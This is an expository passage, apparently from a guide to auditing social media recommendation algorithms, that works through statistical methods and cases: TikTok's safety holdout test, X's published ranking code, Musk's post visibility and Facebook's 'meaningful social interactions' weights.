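Questions about values have a further problem, because holding a value doesn't necessarily mean wanting content that expresses it. A nurse who ranks caring first may open X for football jokes after a shift. If the feed supplies them, the correlation between its content and the nurse's values could be low or negative, even though the nurse is satisfied. Milli and colleagues asked directly about tweets and found a slight overall preference for the ranked timeline, whereas Epstein and colleagues asked about values and found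 an overall mismatch. The studies took place more than a year apart, but both results could be true of the same feed.

An auditor can reduce the pressure to give respectable answers by asking users to choose for someone else. Kim and colleagues asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to put together a news feed for an imaginary person. These participants had said they wanted high-quality news but had engaged with posts from unreliable sources. They chose higher-quality posts than those in a feed designed for engagement, and they considered accuracy and diversity as well as what the person would enjoy. The study can't show how common this gap between stated preferences and engagement is, because the researchers selected only people who had it. People may also choose more responsibly for someone else than for themselves.

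### Feeds ranked by values

If a feed does conflict with a user's values, a platform could let the user change the ranking. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built such a system for X using the same 19 values. A language model estimates how strongly a post expresses each value, and the system combines the estimates into a score:

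score = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₁₉e₁₉

Here e is how strongly the post expresses a value, and w is the weight on that value. The formula has the same form as an engagement ranking score, but the weights come from the user.

In the first of two experiments, with 141 people, the weights came from a questionnaire about values. In the second, 250 people set the weights with sliders and watched their feed change. Participants then saw the reordered feed beside X's original, without labels, and had to say which was which. They were right 72.6% of the time when one value was active and 61.5% of the time when several were.

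Guessing would be right half the time, so these figures overstate how many participants recognised the feed. If everyone who didn't recognise it guessed, the proportion who did was (2 × 0.726) − 1, or about 45%, with one value and 23% with several. People can also recognise a feed without preferring it, and these results don't show that they would be happier with the new feed after a month.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also compared the order of posts in 188 pairs of feeds using Kendall's τ, which is the proportion of pairs of posts that are in the same order in both feeds minus the proportion in opposite orders. The average was 0.06, so about 53% of pairs were in the same order and 47% in opposite orders. The researchers conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want. But a randomly shuffled feed would also have a τ of about zero, so the result shows that X's order is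 nearly unrelated to these values, not that it opposes them. And since the system only reordered posts from participants' own feeds, it could not add better-matched posts that X had left out.

A feed built entirely on a user's values could become very narrow. Epstein told 404 Media that "value echo chambers" were a frightening prospect, but speculated, without data, that many people want to see diverse posts. Stanford HAI reports that the researchers suggest promoting posts that appeal to values shared by people who otherwise disagree.

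The evidence on what people would choose is mixed. Kim and colleagues' participants included diverse content in an imaginary person's feed, while the tweets that Milli and colleagues' participants wanted for themselves included fewer from the other side. An auditor assessing a values-based feed should therefore report how much users say they like it, how much of it comes from people they disagree with, and how much of that is hostile. Otherwise a feed could score well just by removing everyone who disagrees with the user.

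## Reading logs and finding sudden changes

Marta complained only after her feed had changed. Test accounts, experiments and surveys collect data from the day the auditor starts them, so the auditor needs an existing record to reconstruct the week when the accident videos appeared. The ideal record is an exposure log, which lists in chronological order the items a user saw and the user's response to each. Most records auditors can get lack some of this information.

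### What each kind of log leaves out

In data donation, users request a copy of their records from a platform, as EU law entitles them to, and give it to researchers. At a 2026 conference, Felicia Loecherbach described a project in which about 100 Dutch adolescents donated records of 23 million TikTok activities, covering an average of 3.6 years per person. According to Bruns's (2026) notes on the talk, in *The Challenges of Working with TikTok Data Donations*, TikTok supplied only a link and a timestamp for each video, and repeated requests produced different data.

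Researchers then have to look up every video. *SILC* (2026), an engineering paper on video delivery, used histories donated by 100 TikTok users, and the median history contained 46,600 different videos. Some videos are no longer available by then, and these are unlikely to be a random sample, because platforms remove videos that break their rules. Suppose that 5% of the videos a user saw broke the rules, that TikTok has since removed 80% of these, and that 30% of the others have disappeared for other reasons. About a third of the history would then be missing, and rule-breaking videos would make up only 1.5% of what remains.

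The contents also depend on the platform. Analysis & Numbers' *What the Tech Giants don’t want you to know* (2025) covers donations from 219 people in Denmark, most of them young. Some YouTube records went back to 2010, while Instagram's did not show when a user had started watching a post. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes an experiment on political influencers in which 466 people submitted TikTok files, but only 119 of the files contained a viewing history.

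A watch history leaves out the videos that the platform offered but the user didn't open. Suppose two people each open ten accident videos on YouTube in a week. Among 1,000 recommendations, YouTube offered the first person 20 accident videos and the second person 300. Their watch histories look the same, although the first person turned down ten accident videos and the second turned down 290.

This gap is smaller on TikTok, where each video starts playing as soon as it appears. The Danish records include videos that people scrolled past, so they come close to an exposure log. If a file has no watch times, the auditor can estimate them from the intervals between consecutive timestamps. But even a complete exposure log omits the posts that the ranker evaluated but did not select, and it does not record why the others were selected.

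A browser extension can record recommendations that the user ignores and hidden labels that the platform sends with each post. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) compares these labels with the data Meta and TikTok give researchers through their official interfaces. The interfaces omitted fields that appeared to mark content warnings, fact-checks and reduced distribution, which an auditor would want when looking for deliberate demotion. The extension can't recover data from before it was installed, and it doesn't record activity in the phone app.

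Few people donate their data. For *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms*, researchers offered German internet users five euros for a first donation. Only 49 of the 845 TikTok users donated their TikTok data, and only 8 of those 49 did so again about six months later. Donors could delete entries before handing over their files. Nobody deleted TikTok watch history, perhaps because it looks like a list of meaningless links, but some removed searches, comments or the names of accounts they followed. Across the four platforms, donors who deleted something were 31 on average, compared with 38 for the others. The study included only adults, so a sample like this can't support claims about children.

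| Log | What it can contain | What it omits | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donated history | Videos watched and, on TikTok, videos skipped | Details of deleted videos; recommendations the user never opened, on YouTube | People unwilling to donate; often children |
| Browser-extension record | Everything that reached the screen, with its labels | Phone use; anything before installation | People who use only the app or won't install the extension |
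| Platform record | Impressions, shortlists, ranking scores and test groups | Whatever the company did not store or will not release | Users whose records the company has deleted |

### Nearly 900 TikTok histories

The Washington Post collected watch histories from nearly 900 TikTok users in the United States, covering 14.8 million videos. The Philadelphia Inquirer published the results in *TikTok’s mental health ‘rabbit hole’?* (2025). The Post sorted the videos into topics by keywords in their transcripts and on-screen text. It then compared the number of mental health videos among the 50 videos a user received before a given video with the number among the 50 after it. It averaged the differences separately for videos that users had watched at least 90% of and videos they had skipped.

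The Post concluded that mental health videos were "stickier" than others. Users had to skip 2.2 of them to undo the effect of watching one in full, compared with 1.3 for videos about cats or politics. A TikTok spokesperson called the methodology incomplete and said it didn't "reflect the reality of how our recommendation system works".

*Political content and news exposure of German TikTok users*, by Wedel, Pfiffner and colleagues, analyses 624 people's donated watch histories from before the 2025 German election. On average, 5% of the videos were political, and the researchers found no clear evidence that TikTok favoured extreme content. Most of the political videos matched the user's stated preferences, which could be due to the users' own choices, TikTok's ranking, or both.

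### Working through one exposure log

Suppose Marta donates a TikTok log of 2,800 videos over 14 days. The auditor labels each one as an accident video or not, without knowing which ones she watched. Knowing that Marta had watched an unclear dashcam clip might make the auditor more likely to count it as an accident video. The log contains 224 accident videos, or 8% of the total. Marta watched 70 of them and skipped 154.

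For each accident video, the auditor applies the Post's measure:

change = accident videos among the next 50 − accident videos among the previous 50

The average change is +1.1 for the videos Marta watched and −0.5 for those she skipped, so she seems to need to skip 1.1 ÷ 0.5 = 2.2 accident videos to undo the effect of watching one.

But the ratio is 2.2 because Marta skipped 2.2 accident videos for every one she watched (154 ÷ 70). When two accident videos are within 50 places of each other, the later one adds 1 to the earlier one's change, and the earlier one subtracts 1 from the later one's. The changes over the whole log must therefore add up to zero: 70 × 1.1 = 77, and 154 × −0.5 = −77. If every video counts as either watched or skipped, the ratio between the average changes will always equal the number of skips per watch, however the algorithm responds. The Post may have left partly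 watched videos out of both groups, which would weaken the connection. Even so, its figure of 2.2 may reflect how selectively people watch mental health videos more than how TikTok reacts when they skip one.

The difference between the two averages, 1.6 in Marta's case, is more informative, but it might not come from the algorithm either. Accident videos might arrive in clusters whenever a pile-up is in the news. If Marta watches the first few in each cluster and then gets bored, more accident videos will follow the ones she watches than the ones she skips, even if TikTok ignores her behaviour.

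To reduce this problem, the auditor can pair each watched accident video with a skipped one from about the same date. The 50 videos before each should include the same number of accident videos, and the auditor then compares only the 50 videos after each. The pairs may still differ in other ways, for example if Marta had searched for a crash just before watching one of the videos. Cloned accounts like those of Kaplan and colleagues avoid this because the auditor decides which accounts watch the video.

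The auditor then compares Marta with similar users. Suppose accident videos rose from 2% of her feed in the first week to 14% in the second. The auditor looks for other donors in her country who were shown, and watched, about as many accident videos as she did in the first week. If their feeds changed in the same way, the cause is probably something they share with her, such as an ice storm or a general update. If their feeds stayed at about 2%, the auditor should look for something that affected Marta but not them, such as a test group, a fault in only some accounts, or a signal missing from her log.

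Users being compared as similar also have to match on the behaviour the platform responds to. *TikTok and Eating Disorders* reviews a study in which Griffiths and colleagues analysed donated data and found that users with eating disorders received more dieting and toxic pro-eating-disorder videos regardless of their likes. But TikTok also learns from watch time, so two users with the same number of likes may have given it very different signals.

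The auditor also noticed Marta's log because it looked extreme. Among 10,000 users, a few will have extreme feeds by chance, so the auditor should check any pattern found in her log against data from weeks or users that weren't used to find it.

### TikTok's review of one account

In March 2023, after a journalist's enquiry, TikTok staff reviewed the exposure log of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York who had died by suicide in February 2022. They knew something about the account that no outsider could have seen. The review is under court seal, but Bloomberg's *TikTok Withheld a Safety Feature From Millions* (2026) describes its contents.

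The reviewers examined 7,563 videos from the last two weeks, about 540 a day. They classified 73% as sharing themes such as sadness or personal struggles without breaking TikTok's rules, and almost 10% as breaking its rules on suicide and self-harm. The larger category includes both videos about break-ups and testimonies from people who had survived suicide attempts, so its share is a better measure of how repetitive the feed was than of how harmful it was. The reviewers thought that searches for songs about loneliness and hopelessness had probably prompted some of the recommendations.

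In 2021 TikTok developed a change to its algorithm meant to interrupt runs of similar videos on sensitive subjects. By early 2022 the change covered 90% of US users. The other 10%, about 15 million people, were a holdout group, like the one Twitter used to measure the effects of ranking. TikTok's system randomly placed Nasca's account in this group on 25 January 2022. The reviewers wrote that the protective measures therefore "did not take effect on this user by design".

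An outsider with the full log could have seen the searches and the repetition, and would probably have thought they alone explained the feed. Only TikTok's record of test groups showed that a protection was missing.

The reported findings don't show what the feed would have looked like with the protection. They cover only two weeks and include no figures for similar users in the other 90%. The experiment could provide an estimate, because random assignment makes the two groups comparable. In an August 2026 letter, U.S. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal asked TikTok for the complete results. Those results would describe what people saw, but neither they nor the log could establish why one person died.

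The reviewers recommended reducing the holdout group to less than 1% of users and the length of the test from as much as a year to seven days. Fifteen million people is far more than most measurements need. If the remaining users form a much larger comparison group, a holdout of n people has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 2.8 ÷ √n standard deviations at the 5% level. With 100,000 people, that is 0.009 standard deviations. A bigger group mainly helps detect tiny effects and rare outcomes. For example, if one user in 10,000 develops an extremely repetitive feed, a holdout of 100,000 would contain about ten such users. A former member of TikTok's safety staff told Bloomberg that the group was much too large and that the test should have excluded minors.

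Bloomberg and TikTok give different accounts of the test's purpose. According to Bloomberg, TikTok wanted to know whether the safer version would make people use the app less, and the reviewers described a balance between safety and the ability to measure daily use. TikTok told Bloomberg that this was a routine test of whether safety changes were working, and that the company has since refined how it runs such tests.

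New York's attorney general, Letitia James, added the experiment to an existing lawsuit against TikTok in a sealed complaint at the end of August 2026. The allegations became public in October. *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026) quotes the complaint's allegation that TikTok made these users' experience "less safe by design". TikTok confirmed in a court filing that some of its tests leave part of its traffic on "the original experience", but denied that this makes the platform less safe for those users.

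James also alleges that TikTok ran placebo tests in 2023 on "Algo Refresh", a tool for resetting recommendations. According to *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026), the complaint alleges that TikTok gave thousands of users, including children, a version that did nothing, then compared their time on the app and the advertising revenue from them with the same figures for users who had the working version. The company has broadly denied New York's allegations and says that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features. If the allegation is true, the logs of users given the placebo would show the same kind of feed before and after the reset, and an outside auditor could easily mistake the placebo for a fault.

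### Estimating the effect of another ranking policy

Logs can also help to estimate what would have happened under a ranking policy that nobody ran. The usual method is inverse propensity weighting. A propensity is the probability that the existing policy shows a certain kind of item to a certain user. Each impression in the log gets a weight:

weight = probability under the new policy ÷ probability under the old policy

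Impressions that the new policy would produce more often then count for more, and the others count for less.

Suppose a platform asked users whether each of 1,000 videos they were shown had upset them. Users said yes for 100 of the 400 accident videos and 30 of the other 600, an overall rate of 13%. The auditor wants to know what the rate would be if accident videos fell from 40% of the feed to 10%.

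| Videos | Impressions | Upsetting | Weight | Weighted upsetting impressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 400 | 100 | 0.10 ÷ 0.40 = 0.25 | 25 |
| Other | 600 | 30 | 0.90 ÷ 0.60 = 1.5 | 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 130 | | 70 |

The estimated rate is 70 ÷ 1,000, or 7%.

This is correct only if the propensities are right for each user, not just on average. Suppose 520 of the impressions went to people who were having a hard month and found a quarter of all videos upsetting, whatever the subject, and the other 480 went to people who found none upsetting. If the first group received all 400 accident videos, then 100 of those and 30 of the group's other 120 videos were upsetting, as in the table. But replacing the accident videos with others would not help this group, and the overall rate would stay at 13%.

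The mistake was to use a propensity of 40% for everybody. In the first group the propensity was 400 ÷ 520, or 77%, and weights based on that figure give the correct answer of 13%. In the second group it was zero, and no weight can fix that, because the log contains no evidence of how those people would react to accident videos. The method therefore also works only if the old policy had some chance of showing each person everything the new one would show them.

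It also assumes that people would react to each video as they did before, which could be false if the tenth accident video in an hour is more upsetting than the first. Finally, it assumes that the accident videos that remain after the cut are typical of those in the log. If the new policy kept only the most gruesome ones, the rate would be higher than 7%.

Large weights make the estimate imprecise. The effective sample size is

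(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

which is about 727 in the table. If accident videos had made up 1% of the feed and the new policy raised them to 50%, each of the ten in the log would have a weight of 50, and 1,000 impressions would be worth only about 40.

Outsiders can rarely use the method because they don't know the propensities, which are the probabilities that the ranker would show each post. The company may not have useful ones either. If its ranker always shows the highest-scoring post, every probability is one or zero, so the company has to add some randomness to the ranking and record the resulting probabilities.

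### Testing for a sudden change

Marta's feed changed within a week, and the exact date could help identify the cause. A change-point test looks for the date when a series of measurements shifts. Suppose accident videos made up these percentages of her feed on ten days in a row: 4, 6, 5, 5, 5, 9, 11, 10, 10, 10.

The auditor first describes the whole series by its average, 7.5, and adds up the squared errors, which come to 66.5. The auditor then tries every possible date, using one average before it and another after it. A split after the fifth day leaves squared errors of only 4, while a split one day earlier leaves 24.8. The best candidate is therefore the end of the fifth day. The strength of the evidence is

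F = (errors with one average − errors with two) ÷ (errors with two ÷ (days − 2))

which gives 62.5 ÷ 0.5 = 125.

The test picks the best of many dates, so it needs a stricter threshold than a test of one date chosen in advance. For a long series, the 5% threshold rises from about 3.8 to nearly 9. Both figures assume that each day's error is independent of the last. Feeds drift, and a slow drift can look like a jump, so the auditor should also run the test on users with no known change and see how often it raises a false alarm.

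An ice storm on the sixth day could produce the same ten numbers as a software update. To tell them apart, the auditor needs a second series that the storm would affect but the update would not, such as the share of accident videos in a chronological feed. If that share doubled from 1% to 2% on the same day, amplification stayed at 5, and there is no sign that the algorithm changed.

A change may also appear long after its cause. In March 2022 The Verge reported on a fault in Facebook's ranking. Facebook normally moves posts by repeat sharers of misinformation down the feed, but in October 2021 its engineers noticed that such posts were getting up to 30% more views worldwide. The surge faded after a few weeks, then returned repeatedly until the engineers fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. According to internal documents, the fault dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October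 2021. Meta confirmed that demotion had been inconsistent on five occasions, and said there had been no meaningful long-term effect on its metrics.

An outside auditor might well have found the jump in October 2021, but searching that month's software releases would not have uncovered a fault from 2019. A test for a single lasting shift could also have missed temporary surges. The most useful comparison would have been with posts that Facebook doesn't demote. If views rose only for posts it was supposed to demote, the demotion system would be a more likely cause than the news.

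### Views of Elon Musk's posts in July 2024

On 13 July 2024 a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump, and Elon Musk, the owner of X, endorsed Trump the same day. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) investigated in *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* whether X then began to favour Musk's posts. They had some reason to suspect this, because Musk reportedly had about 80 engineers boost his posts in 2023 after one of his posts did worse than a similar one by President Joe Biden.

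The researchers compared Musk's account with other prominent political accounts, including those of Tucker Carlson and Donald Trump Jr, from 1 January to 25 October 2024. They found a change point in mid-July. According to Graham, views of Musk's posts rose by 138%, retweets by 238% and likes by 186%.

But engagement shifted at about that time for every account they examined, as the abstract of their report acknowledges. An assassination attempt on a presidential candidate would have that effect without any change to the algorithm. The researchers therefore estimated how much more Musk's posts gained than the others did:

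extra rise = (Musk after − Musk before) − (others after − others before)

Tech Policy Press' *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* puts the extra rise at about 6.4 million views and equates it with the 138% increase, which implies a starting level of about 4.6 million views.

A difference in raw views can mislead when one account starts with far more views than the others. If the news doubled everybody's views, an account with 4.6 million would gain 3.6 million more than an account with one million, even if X treated them the same. Percentages avoid this problem, and Graham writes that Musk's increases were far larger than those of the other accounts, so his higher starting point probably doesn't explain the whole result.

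Each view also produced about 42% more retweets than before (3.38 ÷ 2.38) and about 20% more likes, which is evidence against a simple boost. If X had merely shown the same sort of posts to more people, these rates should have stayed level, or fallen as the posts reached less interested users. The increase suggests that readers had become keener or that Musk's posts had changed, as one might expect once he had joined the campaign. An engagement-based ranker would then have shown his posts more widely without any change to its code, though X could also have boosted them.

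Comparison accounts control for events that affect every account equally, but not for Musk's endorsement, which was specific to him and happened on the same day. Comparing two feeds from the same users at the same time controls for such events better. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, using feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected in February 2023. Musk appeared in the algorithmic feeds of 179 of 376 participants, but in the chronological feeds of only 94. The news can't easily explain that difference because both feeds came from the same period, but a ranker that favours popular posts might produce it without a special rule for Musk.

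The same comparison also helps explain political skew. Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility from the algorithm than left-leaning ones, but the advantage disappeared when Efstratiou and colleagues adjusted for whether the accounts were verified, whether Musk had replied to or retweeted them, and how agitating their posts were.

Daily pairs of feeds from July 2024 would have allowed a stronger test of whether X favoured Musk. An auditor could have checked whether his share of the algorithmic feed jumped relative to his share of the chronological one. The auditor would also have needed to compare him with accounts whose likes and retweets per view had risen as sharply, because the ranker ordinarily responds to popularity. If X had shown Musk's posts to many more people than theirs, ordinary engagement ranking could not fully explain the difference.

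## Tracing an effect to code, weights and models

A comparison of feeds can show that a recommender caused a pattern without showing which part of the recommender was responsible. Even if the auditor has ruled out the ice storm and Marta's habits, the accident videos could still come from a weight, a sourcing rule, a broken filter, or something the model learned.

### What counts as an explanation

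An explanation should name a component and correctly predict what happens when somebody changes it. "The algorithm rewards engagement" names no component and fits almost any feed. "The weight on watch time fills Marta's feed with accident videos" is a better candidate, because it predicts that most of those videos will disappear if engineers set that weight to zero, and they can reject it if the videos stay.

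Setting one signal to zero and leaving everything else alone is called a removal test. Since a ranking score is a sum, an auditor who knows the weights and the predictions can do the test on paper. In the configuration that X released in August 2026, Antipov reports, a predicted like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and a copied link 20. Suppose the model makes these predictions for two posts, and no other action counts:

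| Post | Like | Reply | Copied link | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| Car crash | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.14 |

The crash ranks above the recipe because of the weight on copied links. Without copied links, the crash scores 0.06 and the recipe 0.07, so the recipe moves ahead. The weight on replies alone doesn't explain the order, even though people are quarrelling under the crash. Without replies, the crash still ranks first, with 0.09 against the recipe's 0.08.

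Removing one signal at a time can also mislead. If the probability of liking the recipe were 0.06, the crash would stay first after either removal, and the auditor might conclude that neither signal affected the ranking. Removing both would put the recipe first. An auditor who suspects several signals should therefore test them in combination too.

How much of this an auditor can do depends on access:

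| What the auditor has | What the auditor can work out | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Code without its settings | Which mechanisms exist, and in what order they act | How strong they are, and whether the company has switched them on |
| Code with the weights | How a given set of predictions becomes a score | What the model predicts, and why |
| A trained model to run | How a prediction changes when one input changes | Whether the live model behaves in the same way |
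| Predictions logged for past feeds | How those feeds would have looked without one signal | How users would have reacted to the different feeds |
| An internal experiment that removes one signal | What users then see and do | Effects that take longer, or that require everyone's feed to change |

Recalculating old feeds from logged predictions can give different results from running an experiment. The recalculation keeps the shortlist, the users' habits and the model fixed. In an experiment, people see different posts and respond differently, and their responses then affect the ranking. For example, removing the weight on copied links might cut crash videos by a tenth in recalculated feeds but by a third after a month of real use. Both figures would be correct, because only the second includes this feedback loop.

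### Walking backwards through X's code

Most outsiders who get any code at all get it without the settings. Bekavac and Mayer, in the audit they published in November 2026, worked out a method for this situation and applied it to X's 2025 release. The repository contains about 615,000 lines spread over dozens of services. They considered it unrealistic to read it from the bottom up, and even a complete reading would miss the weights, thresholds and experiment settings, which X had not released. They started instead at the finished feed and traced each decision back to its source. This "backwards walk" has five steps:

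1. List the components that X's public statements describe as live or recently changed. The statements serve only to decide what to inspect.
2. Start with the code that assembles the feed, and follow its connections to each component on the list.
3. Check that the feed's code can reach the component, and set aside whatever it can't reach.
4. Follow each signal the component uses upstream, until its source turns up in the repository or the trail leaves it.
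5. Assign the component to one of four classes of inspectability, and record every missing dependency as a dead end.

| Class | What the auditor can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The formula that converts an author's reputation to a score from 0 to 100 |
| Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values in use | The multiplier for posts by accounts the viewer doesn't follow, 0.75 unless X overrides it |
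| Interface only | A request to an outside service, and the kind of answer that comes back | The component that attaches labels from X's language model, Grok, to each post |
| Opaque | A name | The internal table of "evergreen" posts, which X selects for extra distribution |

The third step, the reachability check, prevented a serious error. The 2025 update rebuilt the "For You" feed around a single sequence of steps but left three sequences from 2023 in the repository. Those old files refer to 36 parameters that the 2025 release doesn't define. X had published all 36, with their default values, in July 2023, and the rebuilt feed never runs the files that use them. Without the check, an auditor could easily have reported them as secret settings. Some belonged to filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and links, so a careless auditor could also have cited unused code as evidence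 that X was suppressing its rivals.

The check follows only the connections in the released code, and X may connect that code differently on its servers. When Bekavac and Mayer call code live, they mean that the feed in the released code can reach it.

### Thirteen dead ends

After setting aside the unreachable code, Bekavac and Mayer counted 13 places where live code depends on something X had not released.

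| Part of the system | What is missing | Dead ends |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | The main ranking model; an alternative model; the services that score how well a post fits a user's interests; the settings and data behind authors' reputation scores; the 30 weights in use | 5 |
| Grok's labels | The prompts and model that produce them; the definitions of the labels; the key to the topic categories | 3 |
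| Evergreen posts and video | The process that fills the evergreen table; the process that fills the index of evergreen videos; the product behind the feed's video carousel | 3 |
| Verification | The source of the gold, grey and legacy badges | 1 |
| Switches | Which of the optional parts X has turned on | 1 |

Ten of the 13 are interface only or opaque. The logic is visible for the other three, which are the reputation settings, the switches and the ranking weights. The missing weights still matter because all 30 default to zero, so running the published formula with its defaults would give every post the same base score.

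Bekavac and Mayer conclude that the components that filter and rank posts are among the least inspectable. This is true of the models and labels behind those decisions, but some written rules, such as the 48-hour age limit, can be fully inspected. The most consequential judgements come from models that run as separate services. The code sends the ranking model a description of a post and receives fifteen probabilities. It also fetches Grok's label for the post and removes the post if the label is "spam". Nothing in the release defines "spam", "low quality" or "slop", so an auditor can find the line that removed a post but not why it was labelled spam.

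Companies also have reasons to keep these components secret. Ranking logic is commercially valuable, and spammers could use a published threshold to stay just below it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* raised a similar concern that people could use the 2023 release to game the ranking. Outsiders can't tell from the code whether such a reason justifies a particular omission.

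Publishing Grok's prompts would only partly help auditors. A language model may label the same post differently on a second run, and X's code uses one stored label for each post. To explain why X filtered a post in the past, an auditor would need both the prompt and the stored label.

### Features that exist and features that act

One of Grok's labels gives a post's political inclination as left, right or neutral. An auditor investigating a political skew might think the search was over. But a comment in the code states that the label is only for measurement, and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, multiplier or model input in the release that uses it. Deleting the label would therefore change nothing in the released ranking, and as an explanation of the skew it fails. (Services that X has not released could still use it. The system can also log how many left, right and neutral posts it served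 to each viewer, though this logging is off by default.)

A similar counter had embarrassed Twitter in 2023. According to Messing, the company's first release included code that measured how often the system served tweets from specific groups of users. Twitter deleted the code from the public repository within about a day, but that alone would not have stopped the running system from counting.

Paid verification is harder to judge. The 2025 code no longer contains Twitter's 2023 multipliers for subscribers' posts, but the ranking model still uses the author's verification status as an input, which might raise a post's score, lower it or make no difference. Bekavac and Mayer suggest asking X to score matched posts with the status switched on and off. This removal test on a single input would take the company little effort.

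The code also includes an optional setting, off by default, that multiplies each ranking weight by a random factor that varies by user and day. If X turned it on, twin accounts with identical histories would get different feeds, and an auditor could mistake the difference for one of X's experiments.

### The rewritten recommender

In January 2026, X published a rewritten system in a separate repository. Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse it, because they had already begun their work and X's help pages still referred to the older code. The dead ends they reached are therefore in the 2025 release, and X may since have replaced some of the parts involved.

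The new ranking model, Phoenix, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. X adapted the design from Grok-1, an earlier model xAI had released openly. Phoenix uses the user's history to predict about fifteen possible actions on each post. In the documentation for its May update, X (2026) says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A hand-engineered feature is a fact that a programmer chose to calculate for the model, such as how often the user has liked this author before. Phoenix must infer such patterns from the user's history.

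The repository became more useful in stages. In January, X (2026) described the Phoenix code as example code. The May update added a small, trained two-layer model that anyone can download and run, and the system that classifies posts and detects spam. The August release added the ranking weights, the filtering code, and the code that X uses to train and run Phoenix, with synthetic data for outsiders to experiment on. This release made the published code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

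According to Antipov, the August weights apply to predicted probabilities, and on average a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like. People immediately misread the weights, which are −234 for a report and 0.5 for a like, as meaning that one report cancels 468 likes. X added an explanation the next day. If the predicted probabilities are 0.05 for a like and 0.00005 for a report, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.012, less than half as much.

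The same caution applies to copied links, whose weight is 40 times that of a like. If people copy links a hundredth as often as they like posts, copied links add only 40% as much to the average score as likes do. Their effect on the order also depends on how much the predictions vary between posts, because a prediction that is the same for every post doesn't change the order. An auditor therefore needs the predictions as well as the weights to find out which signals matter.

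Outsiders still lack the predictions. *What's missing*, an unsigned guide to the August code, lists the absent parts: the trained weights of the live Phoenix model, the prompts for classifying posts, the advertising auction, and the code that builds a user's action history. Several thresholds have a placeholder of 9.99. An anonymous guide is weak evidence, so an auditor should check each item against the repository. But X's own documentation for May also offered only the small model.

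Code is less informative when ranking is learned. The 2023 boost for subscribers was written in the code, but how Phoenix treats accident videos depends on its training data and isn't specified in any line of code. Training Phoenix on synthetic data shows how it learns, but not what it has learned from X's users. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* expresses doubt that publishing the code will bring clarity, partly because Grok's role in choosing posts is uncertain.

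After Phoenix has made its predictions, hand-written rules adjust the ranking. They multiply the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, reduce the scores of an author's repeated posts, and move some posts by accounts with few followers towards about fifteenth place. These rules are much easier to test than the model. If small accounts suddenly became more visible, an auditor could name the boost for new authors as the cause and predict that the gain would stop at the thresholds in the code, which include 1,000 followers and an age of 24 hours.

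Phoenix scores each post independently of the other candidates, so an auditor with the live model could change one fact about a post, score it again and attribute the whole difference to that fact. The later rules do depend on the other posts, because an author's second post loses points only if the first one is in the feed.

X also began testing a tool that shows people the labels on their accounts and posts. Social Media Today quotes the company as wanting people to be able to check whether X is limiting their reach. Some labels remove a post from strangers' recommendations but leave it visible to followers, which would explain a sudden fall in views. But the tool gives monthly totals instead of a record for each post, and it is meant for people who post, so a viewer such as Marta couldn't use it to find out why she sees particular posts.

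All this assumes that X runs the code it publishes. In July 2026 Elon Musk promised to open the entire codebase after a security review and to invite third parties to verify that the running system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, mentions that unnamed researchers saw the August code before its release, but reading code in advance is a much weaker check than the one Musk promised. To confirm a match, a reviewer could run a sample of real feed requests through the published code, with the live model and settings, and compare the results with the feeds that users received.

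An auditor who wants to explain a feed from a particular day needs the code and weights from that day. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that Musk said in January that X would repeat the release every four weeks. In 2023 he had said that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours. At that rate, even releases that arrived every four weeks could miss a dozen or more versions in between.

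### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Unlike code, internal documents can show the reasons for a weight and what happened after someone changed it. The fullest public record of this kind concerns Facebook's News Feed and comes from documents that became public in 2021.

Towards the end of 2017, Facebook's staff were worried about falling engagement. CNN Business' *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes how the company quickly planned a new metric in December and launched it early in 2018. The metric, "meaningful social interactions", gave points for likes, comments and even replies to event invitations, and took into account how closely the people involved were connected. Gizmodo's introduction to the documents notes that Mark Zuckerberg publicly presented the metric as a way to put personal connections first. The company could have wanted both connection and activity, but a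 post that made strangers fight would count as a success only if the aim was activity.

According to the CNN report carried by KVIA, the company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what they valued and found that they cared more about who they interacted with than about the type of interaction. Staff used the answers to adjust the weights for different relationships.

*How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the documents, gives some of the point values for January 2018. A like earned 1 point, a reshare 5, and a text comment 15 to 30 depending on its length. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* revealed that Facebook began weighting emoji reactions five times as heavily as likes in 2017.

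One post shows how heavily such weights can favour comments. Later in 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of his own company's article "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". The Wall Street Journal (2021) reports that the article received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. At the January values, the shares would be worth 65,000 points and the comments between 240,000 and 480,000, so comments would supply about four-fifths of the total or more. The real calculation also depended on who was commenting on whose post, but the formula had no way to distinguish an argument from a friendly conversation.

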